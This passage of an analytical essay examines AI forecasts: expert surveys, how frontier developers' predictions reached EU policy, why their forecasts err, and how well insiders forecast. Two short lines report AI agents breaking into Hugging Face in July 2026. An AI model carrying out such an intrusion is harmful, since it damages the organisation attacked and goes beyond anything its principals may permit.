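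The last condition makes the headline date earlier than the full forecast implies. If there is an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives this century and, in that case, a 50 percent chance that it arrives by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 percent. Experts gave 2065 as the date by which AGI was 75 percent likely on the same assumption, or 60 percent likely overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because multiplying the medians of two separate questions does not give the exact median of the combined forecast.

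The panel's definition excludes physical work, so it should be easier to satisfy than AI Impacts' "every task", yet the panel's date is later. The groups and the questions both differ, so it is unclear which explains the gap. The institute's wording also isn't fully consistent, since a footnote describes AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

Asking experts what the panel will agree on gives a vague question a clear resolution, but their answers are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The average expert had instead predicted that 23 percent of panellists would say the world most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure of that figure would be almost certain that the panel would reject the scenario. The institute restored the original wording after a critic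 known as titotal raised the problem, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Unlike AI Impacts, the panel surveys the same people repeatedly. In both 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040. The average rating rose slightly, by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. On this scale, one point separates a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, from a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

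### Test scores and effects in the world

These results suggest that experts underestimate how quickly AI will improve on tests. Other forecasts have overestimated progress, including *AI 2027*'s forecast for SWE-bench Verified and most of the 2025 predictions that jessicata graded. The underestimates come from broad panels, while the overestimates come mostly from people who expected rapid progress and chose to publish a prediction.

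Few forecasts of AI's effects in the world can be checked yet, so there is much less evidence that experts overestimate those effects. The panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10 percent. The tournament's questions on employment in rich countries and on software's share of the American economy also resolve in 2030.

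The closest evidence comes from climate technology. Experts in the tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. These technologies need factories, cheap power and paying customers, much as driverless cars needed depots and permits. This similarity makes it plausible that experts will also overestimate how fast AI spreads, but two misses in another field are not enough to establish that.

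### Industry, academia and the frontier companies

The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of the panel's industry members and those of computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. But "industry" covers far more than the companies that train the leading models. The leaders of those companies expect much more progress than the median expert does.

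The AI Impacts organisers think their data probably under-represent staff of frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers at frontier developers and found academics more sceptical than them of explosive growth, but the sample was too small to measure the difference. The practitioners in Finland and Singapore, who put AGI anywhere from 15 to 300 years away, worked outside the frontier companies.

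Experts also differ from superforecasters on whether AI research will speed up sharply. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that progress equal to that of the six years from 2018 to 2024 would soon take only two years, a threefold speedup. The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). METR later estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic, but measured it against a different period, so the estimate does not settle the question.

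No published breakdown appears to compare the accuracy of frontier developers' employees with that of academics. The institute grouped its tournament scores by expertise rather than employer. Its panel could eventually provide the comparison if it includes enough people from those companies and the institute scores them as a separate group.

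## How developers' forecasts reach government policy

Governments have to plan for AI and decide whose forecasts to use, although nobody has established whether frontier developers forecast better than academics. In 2025 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, adopted a very early date for human-like AI. When campaigners asked for its evidence, it named four experts, three of whom were chief executives of companies that sell AI or the chips that run it.

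### From "some expect" to "we expect"

In February 2025, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a summit in Paris, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). At a conference on the EU budget on 20 May, she gave nearly the same date but presented it as the Commission's own expectation. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought" AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (Combs 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*).

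AI companies were giving similar dates. Anthropic, for example, had told the White House in March that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026.

She was arguing for a flexible budget. Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quotes her as saying that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, so the budget would need to "respond fast". That is sensible whether or not AI approaches human reasoning in 2026. If a forecast can move by 24 years between one budget and the next, the EU has a good reason to keep money in reserve.

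The move from 2050 to 2026 may also exaggerate how much expert opinion had changed. Von der Leyen didn't say who had expected 2050, but the date resembles those from surveys of AI researchers, such as the 2047 date AI Impacts reported for machines that outperform people at every task. Researchers would presumably have given an earlier date for approaching human reasoning. Part of the change probably also came from listening to different people.

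### The sources the Commission named

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its departments' professional knowledge and an analysis of the scientific literature. It named Amodei, Altman, Jensen Huang (head of the chipmaker Nvidia) and Yoshua Bengio (a professor in Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize).

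According to Combs, the ICCL's complaint mentions only the three executives. Bengio's presence weakens the charge that the Commission had simply repeated marketing, since he is a leading scientist who often warns about AI. But he was only one scientist alongside three executives.

The list doesn't prove who persuaded von der Leyen, because the Commission supplied it after the speech. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that, according to the ICCL, which complained to the European Ombudsman, at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT. If officials used a chatbot to look for support months later, the four names show how they defended the claim but not where it came from. The list does show that officials were willing to offer chief executives as evidence.

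On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200 signatures. The scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence, and described the executives' claims as "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". Their financial interest is a good reason to distrust the executives, but it is only weak evidence against the date. They could still be right, especially if they have seen models that nobody else has.

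A spokesperson for the Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That is easier to defend than what von der Leyen had said. But she had used the word "approach", which others left out. Lifeboat Foundation wrote "human-level AI by 2026" in its headline, and MLex reported her as claiming that AI would reach human-level reasoning. Much of the argument was about this stronger claim, which she had not made.

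### The claim at the end of 2026

Von der Leyen's claim came without criteria for judging it, so whether it has come true depends on how it is read. Read loosely, it has come true, since AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and can now complete some software tasks that take a person 16 hours. But it may already have been true in that sense when she spoke, because OpenAI's o1 had outperformed PhD holders on a science test in 2024. The claim looks wrong if it means that AI reasons about as well as people in most kinds of intellectual work. Anthropic's staff, for example, still direct the company's research.

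By June 2026, von der Leyen was describing AI as developing exponentially, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. Her claim included no deadline.

It is harder to show that the 2025 statement changed any policy. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), by two critics who supported the letter, cites the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". But the plan came out in April 2025, a month before the budget speech, so the speech cannot have caused it. Both may reflect the same beliefs. Shrishak and Birhane also object to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years, and to an internal AI project costing about €7 million over three years. Officials could have chosen both without expecting AGI, because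 ordinary AI also needs data centres and office staff can use today's chatbots.

Developers' warnings have reached the European Commission too. In September 2023 von der Leyen quoted that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Altman and Amodei had signed, and then praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had designed in the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that such warnings served the industry, though probably without a secret agreement among executives. The order of her remarks suggests a link but doesn't show that the warning led her to prefer voluntary rules, since someone who feared extinction could just as easily demand strict laws.

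### Three visions of risk and the rules they suggest

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines how different pictures of AI's dangers lead to different rules. It compares one manifesto-like text from each of three groups: people who fear AI could cause human extinction, "accelerationists" who want faster development, and critical scholars who study AI's present harms. The comparison covers what each text says about the future, society, science and people's power to change course.

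| Text | Expected future | Rules it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by MIRI | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments act | An international "off switch", with strict limits or a halt |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Markets and technology bring abundance | As little regulation as possible |
| *Research Philosophy*, by the Distributed AI Research Institute | AI deepens inequality unless affected communities gain power | Community control, including a right to refuse harmful systems |

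Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's own remedy. They find similar thinking in government policy. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk categories, which assumes that officials can recognise the risks in advance. President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied extra requirements above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, as though more computing always meant more danger. President Trump's 2025 order treats AI as a race for leadership in which rules get in the way. Oldenburg and Papyshev view Britain's AI Security Institute more favourably. It studies both possible catastrophes and already observable harms.

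The paper shows what the three groups want better than it shows their influence. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. None of the texts they study comes from a company that trains frontier models, so they leave out the kind of source the Commission cited. They also use the word "deterministic" too loosely. MIRI predicts disaster *unless* governments act, which leaves the outcome up to governments. And a computing threshold needn't assume that computing equals danger, since regulators may choose it because computing, unlike harm, can be measured before anyone has used a model.

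As an alternative, they recommend that governments try rules on a small scale, record the harm that AI systems actually cause, compensate victims and revise the rules with the public's help. One objection is that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. They reply that governments can still take precautions, and that nuclear regulators combine models of rare disasters with lessons from accidents. They leave open whether AI is similar enough to nuclear power for the same method to work. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face gives their approach some support, since it was serious enough to learn from and did little economic damage. But relying on such lessons means forecasting that small failures will come before large ones.

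### Who argues over AI's future in three countries

In 2025, Vanessa Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng published a study of visions of AI in Germany, the United States and China. They interviewed 40 experts from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society. For each interview, they recorded who promoted which vision, how desirable it seemed and what it might lead to. They then identified the three dominant visions in each country.

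| Country | Dominant visions | Who has most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A race for digital sovereignty; a tool under human control; cooperation for innovation | Government, industry, academics and NGOs, with no single leader |
| United States | A race for global dominance; a key technology for the future; a tool | Industry, which also funds many academics and NGOs |
| China | A trustworthy solution to social problems; a stumbling superpower; a tech culture that chases quick returns | Central government, supported by industry |

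The idea of a race and the fear of being left behind appeared in all three countries. Richter and her colleagues argue that companies benefit from this fear because they can ask for money and favourable rules in the name of national competition.

One American interviewee said that most policymakers don't understand the language of technology but are familiar with the language of economists. If so, a forecast about growth or losing to China will get through to officials more easily than a test score. This is one person's opinion, but it offers a partial explanation of how developers' claims reach officials, which Oldenburg and Papyshev's paper lacks.

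Governments also influence companies. A Chinese interviewee who had studied in Britain recalled being told to stay abroad if his business wasn't about AI, because Chinese policy focused only on AI and semiconductors. Another complained that firms constantly chased trends set by the government or investors. Richter and her colleagues found that companies in Germany and China adopted government-led visions. Companies may therefore forecast what officials already want to hear.

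The study cannot show how common these opinions are. Its Chinese interviews also leave out journalists, who declined to take part, and NGOs, which the researchers did not include. Some of the pessimism looks dated. Several Chinese interviewees regretted that their country had produced nothing like ChatGPT, but the best Chinese models have since come to be only months behind the best American ones.

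### The cost of listening and of not listening

Officials who ignore developers miss early information. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before relied partly on unreleased models and internal data. Broad panels of experts have also repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, so a government that consulted only them might have prepared too late. But relying on developers means adopting the forecasts of people who want investment, customers or rules that suit them. In the United States, officials may struggle to find a disinterested second opinion because the industry funds so much of the research and advocacy.

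Officials don't always have to decide whose forecast is right. Greenblatt thought Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 implied a chance of about 50 percent, while his own estimate was 6 percent. Suppose a government could spend €20 million on a safety team that would prevent €1 billion of damage if powerful AI arrived by then. The team is worth its cost if the chance is above 2 percent, so both forecasts justify it. Now suppose the government could spend €20 billion on a project that would return €40 billion if powerful AI arrived by then and nothing otherwise. The project is worth its cost only if the chance is above 50 percent, so it would lose money on average under Greenblatt's estimate and only break even under Anthropic's. The costs and returns in these examples are invented, but they show why officials can prepare for an early date without committing a large budget to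 it.

### Remedies

Governments can employ people able to question what developers tell them. The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July 2026 the Commission added a team of 38 to work on AI risks, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The Commission can also seek outside advice. ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science* describes how it used its Scientific Advice Mechanism to get recommendations on AI in research from scientists nominated by academies. The same process would have suited the question of when AI might approach human reasoning, though a formal review takes much longer than preparing a speech.

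Independent evaluation lets officials check a company's claims without trusting its summary, but evaluators need access to the model. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Both a company and its government can limit such access. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, which shows how much European officials depend on US decisions.

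Developers could also disclose their internal measurements to regulators in confidence. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has objected that publishing the causes of the company's acceleration would help others go faster, and confidential disclosure would partly address this. A regulator could see the full data and publish only whether it supported the company's conclusion. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but would no longer depend entirely on the company and an evaluator working with the company's permission.

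Declarations of interest help people judge advice. In June 2026, 41 members of the European Parliament asked to see the mandate and declaration of interests of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Siemens chairman whom the Commission had appointed to advise it on AI in industry. They also asked for an assessment of his possible conflicts of interest, according to Newswav's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*. The interests of Altman, Amodei and Huang were already obvious, but listeners needed to know that the Commission was relying on the three men.

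If the Commission had published its sources with the speech, the ICCL would not have had to wait three months for them. Publishing sources might also expose ordinary mistakes. The Commission cited an article to support its research commissioner's claim about AI and patents, but Science|Business found that the article did not mention AI's effect on patents.

Officials could also specify how to judge whether any forecast they use came true. Von der Leyen's might have read: "By 31 December 2026, an AI system on sale in the EU will do at least as well as the median graduate on 80 of 100 unpublished reasoning problems." The Commission would have added a probability and asked independent scientists to choose the problems and grade the answers without knowing which came from AI. Such a test would cover only part of human reasoning, but writing it would have required officials to decide what they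 meant by "approach" before the speech.

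## Why developers' forecasts go wrong, and what insiders know

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen thought money had distorted the executives' forecasts. Other possible causes are the kind of people who join AI companies, the way people plan their own projects, and the habit of mistaking a working system for one in wide use. These causes would produce different errors, so past forecasts support some explanations better than others. Developers also know things that outsiders don't, which should make some of their forecasts unusually good.

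### Commercial incentives

A company that needs investors benefits when people expect large profits soon, so its executives have a reason to predict early dates and large effects. The same executives may have a reason to sound modest when they speak to regulators or to workers afraid for their jobs. If incentives cause the errors, forecasts should change with the audience.

Some of the best evidence that incentives distort forecasts comes from finance. Investment banks earn fees for selling companies' shares, and they also employ analysts to forecast those companies' earnings. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations*, found that analysts were more optimistic about a company's long-term growth when their own bank had sold its shares. Their forecasts of its near-term earnings were generally no higher than other analysts',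 perhaps because investors could soon check them. If AI executives behave similarly, incentives will distort their promises about the 2030s more than their claims about next year's model.

Incentives are a weaker explanation for disagreements among people who profit from the same technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) quotes Marc Andreessen, himself an AI investor, accusing some chief executives of warning about AI out of self-interest. The paper attributes these disagreements mainly to different beliefs about how technology changes. Simon's 1957 chess forecast was off by thirty years even though he had no AI company to finance.

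### Who joins the companies

Suppose five researchers estimate when AGI will arrive, and their answers are 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050. The two with the earliest dates find the work urgent and join an AI company, while the other three stay at universities. The average date at the company is about 2032, compared with 2040 for the whole group, although nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind.

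If this kind of selection occurs, insiders should give earlier dates than outsiders. The AGI researchers in AI Impacts' collection expected human-level AI much sooner than other AI researchers did, and some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed had seen believers move to the frontier developers.

But earlier dates are wrong only if the outsiders are right. If AGI arrives in 2032, the company in the example will have hired the two people with the best judgement. Nobody can yet say which group's AGI forecasts are closer. On narrower questions, such as how AI would perform at the mathematics olympiad, broad panels of experts have underestimated progress.

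### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term *planning fallacy* in 1979 for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 55. Even their worst-case estimate, 49 days, was too short. People in the paper's experiments tended to imagine the steps of their plan and ignore how long earlier projects had taken. They did not underestimate how long other people would need.

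We would therefore expect developers to be too optimistic about their own products but less so about their rivals'. Musk's robotaxi deadlines fit this pattern, and so does Amodei's forecast about AI-written code if he meant Anthropic's code. OpenAI's research intern is an exception because the company announced it on time, though OpenAI also wrote the test. The fallacy cannot explain why surveyed researchers, most of whom were not forecasting their own projects, underestimated AI's test scores.

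The usual remedy is to ask how long similar projects took. A company planning a robotaxi service in a new city can look at how long it took in cities where it already operates. Someone forecasting AGI has no obvious comparison. A forecast based on the decades after 1957 would put AGI much further away than one based on the years since 2020.

### Capability mistaken for diffusion

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would soon outperform them. He has since withdrawn the forecast. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Ethan Zuckerman reported in Prospect that it also had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton had gone from predicting what AI could do to predicting whether hospitals would still need radiologists.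 Even where AI reads some scans well, a hospital may have more scans to read and other work for its radiologists.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this mistake is common among AI developers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to be very large but to take decades, because companies have to turn an invention into products, people have to start using them, and organisations then have to change how they work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product built on them.

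Each stage has its own delays. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, made a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Systems that learn by trial and error are limited by how fast they can safely make errors. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, needed hours of play against itself, while driverless cars have needed more than two decades.

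Counting users can hide these delays. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor say developers are especially likely to overlook the delays because they follow progress through tests. Tests favour tasks with a clear right answer, which are seldom the hardest part of a job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law, and a lawyer also has to decide which argument to make for a client. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers should be fairly accurate about capabilities but expect the effects too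 early. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario fits this pattern, as he has conceded that its predictions about society were much worse than those about the technology. However, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the AI community "consistently" overestimates real-world impact, and they support this with examples, not a count of forecasts.

### Replies to "AI as Normal Technology"

Kokotajlo's group replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limits lie outside the AI, so a better design cannot remove them. For example, an AI that improves its own code does not make a medical regulator work faster. In November 2025, the two sides set out what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but Kokotajlo's group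 still expected progress to accelerate rapidly once AI automated AI research.

The argument about slow diffusion applies least to AI companies themselves, which can use a new model as soon as they finish training it, without waiting for a supplier or, in most cases, a regulator. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic makes that judgement look too confident, although people still direct the research. Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. But even very fast progress inside AI companies would not refute their claim about slow diffusion in hospitals and factories.

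A 2026 reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, argues that AI is not similar to earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual at first. This is a good objection, because an accelerating process can also start slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor have given their critics little to test in the meantime. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025.

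The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI is normal at all, and he cited average economic growth and unemployment below 5 percent as signs that its effects on work were still modest. Such national figures could miss losses in a smaller group, such as young people looking for a first job. In their May 2026 response, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor still expect the labour market to change slowly, but they point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Forecasts of harm may therefore come true much sooner than forecasts of benefits that depend on the same capability.

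### What insiders see first

Employees of a frontier developer use its models before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, giving its staff a seven-month lead. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the gap between the most advanced capabilities and publicly available ones is "at most a few months". Companies can also predict some of a large model's results before they train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power.

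No published study appears to measure how far ahead insiders are, but these facts allow a rough estimate.

| Subject of the forecast | Insiders' likely lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of coming models | 3 to 9 months | They use unreleased models and see the results of small training runs |
| The company's computing power | 1 to 2 years | It orders chips and electricity long before it can use them |
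| The arrival of AGI | A few months | They see the next model, not the ones after it |
| Jobs and adoption elsewhere | Little or none | Other organisations make the decisions |

A seven-month lead matters a great deal when progress is fast. If time horizons double every four months, an unreleased model seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long as the best public model can. An insider with access to it has an excellent basis for predicting what the public will be using several months later. But the lead makes little difference to a forecast of AGI that might be wrong by ten years. The lead could grow if companies keep their best models for internal use.

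Insiders can make good forecasts from public information. jessicata recorded a 2025 prediction by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Schrittwieser had extended METR's published trend, which anyone could have done. On METR's tests, models could work that long by February, though only with a 50 percent success rate. At an 80 percent success rate, they had reached about three hours in May. Amodei probably knew more than any outsider about how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing, but his six-month forecast was still too early.

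### The certainty trough

People with the best information about a technology can be less confident in it than people who know less. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) makes this argument, drawing on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's research into how engineers established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produce the evidence are fairly uncertain, because they know the assumptions and awkward results behind each figure. Uncertainty is lowest, forming the trough, among people who are committed to the technology but rely on others' results, such as the managers of a missile programme. It rises again among people who distrust the programme or support an alternative, such as bomber aircraft.

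Chief executives mostly resemble the programme managers. Their companies depend on the technology, and they learn about many experiments from summaries that may leave out the doubts. Amodei is harder to classify because he did research on scaling before he ran a company. Even so, Anthropic's leaders publicly gave higher figures for Claude's share of the code than those in the company's own report, which were based on a stricter count. By contrast, METR's staff, who study how AI affects productivity, were the most cautious group in its survey.

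Researchers at frontier developers fit the curve less well, since many have told interviewers that they expect AI to automate AI research or cause mass job losses. Part of the explanation may be that people who train models know the models' weaknesses first-hand but are outsiders on questions about jobs. Many developers are also enthusiastic users of their own product, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial were mistaken about whether AI saved them time.

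### Expectations that help to cause what they describe

A *self-fulfilling expectation* helps cause the event it describes, and Moore's law is the standard example in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. The chip industry's joint forecasts, known as roadmaps, helped keep up the pace. A company that made chip-printing machines would lose customers if it was late, and would have nobody to sell to if it was much too early. Each firm therefore aimed for the expected date because it thought the others would. The last of these roadmaps came out in 2016, by which time physical limits had made it very difficult and expensive to shrink the components further.

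O'Reilly notes, in a discussion of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that the belief that AGI is near has also affected investment, government policy and economic expectations. Investors who believe it pay for data centres, and the extra computing power produces better models, which attract more investors. Forecasts of AI spending are therefore partly self-fulfilling.

Forecasts of AGI are only weakly self-fulfilling. Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, doubling computing power once is worth a little under four months of progress, so optimism that doubled investment once would bring AGI only a few months closer. Continued belief matters more, because the growth rate depends on investors spending more each year. If they lost confidence, a forecast that would otherwise have come true could fail.

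Suppliers also can't work out what to build from "AGI by 2027", as they could from a roadmap. And investors can't buy public trust or a regulator's permission the way they buy chips. People who expected driverless cars soon put billions of dollars into them, but the best-known deadlines were still missed. A warning may even prove false because people believed it, if companies slow down in response to a forecast of disaster.

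### Why a list of failures has no hit rate

A list of developers' failed predictions cannot show how often they are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that came true. Suppose one forecaster makes 100 predictions and 80 come true, while another makes ten and none do. The list would have 20 entries for the first forecaster and ten for the second, so the first would look worse despite being right far more often.

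The 44 statements that Keenable collected are an example of this selection. The chess player David Levy won a well-known bet against computers in 1978, but he appears on the list only because he lost later extensions of it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave probabilities for a range of dates, and Keenable counts the early end of his range as a miss. Keenable explains its rules and does not claim to have found every mistaken forecast. The list is useful for finding the kinds of promises that fail, such as robotaxi deadlines, but not for comparing Musk, who has six entries, with someone who has one.

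jessicata's yearly collection avoids part of this problem, because she records many predictions before anyone knows the result. But she still chooses which ones to include. A hit rate requires a forecaster to publish a complete set of predictions and grade them all.

Since 2018, the State of AI Report (2026) has ended each year with predictions for the next 12 months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for those that were partly right. This rate is hard to compare with other forecasters' because they can raise theirs by predicting likely events, while the report often predicts unusual ones, such as the collapse of a particular takeover.

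Many of the report's failed predictions were right about the direction of events but too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not happened by 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report's team also says it is better at predicting technology companies than governments and dealmakers. Its results up to the 2024 edition only partly support this. Forecasts about the industry scored 75 percent with half credit, and those about investment and geopolitics scored 38 percent. But forecasts about policy scored 67 percent, slightly more than those about research. Most of these categories contain fewer than ten predictions, so one or two results could change the order.

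Air Street Capital, a firm that invests in AI companies, publishes the report, and the people who make the predictions also grade them. They give a reason for each grade, so readers can disagree. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits and five were partly right, so the score is 20 percent if only hits count and 70 percent if partial successes count in full. Because this is an investor's record, it is little evidence of how accurate the developers themselves are. No frontier developer appears to keep a similar public record of its executives' forecasts.
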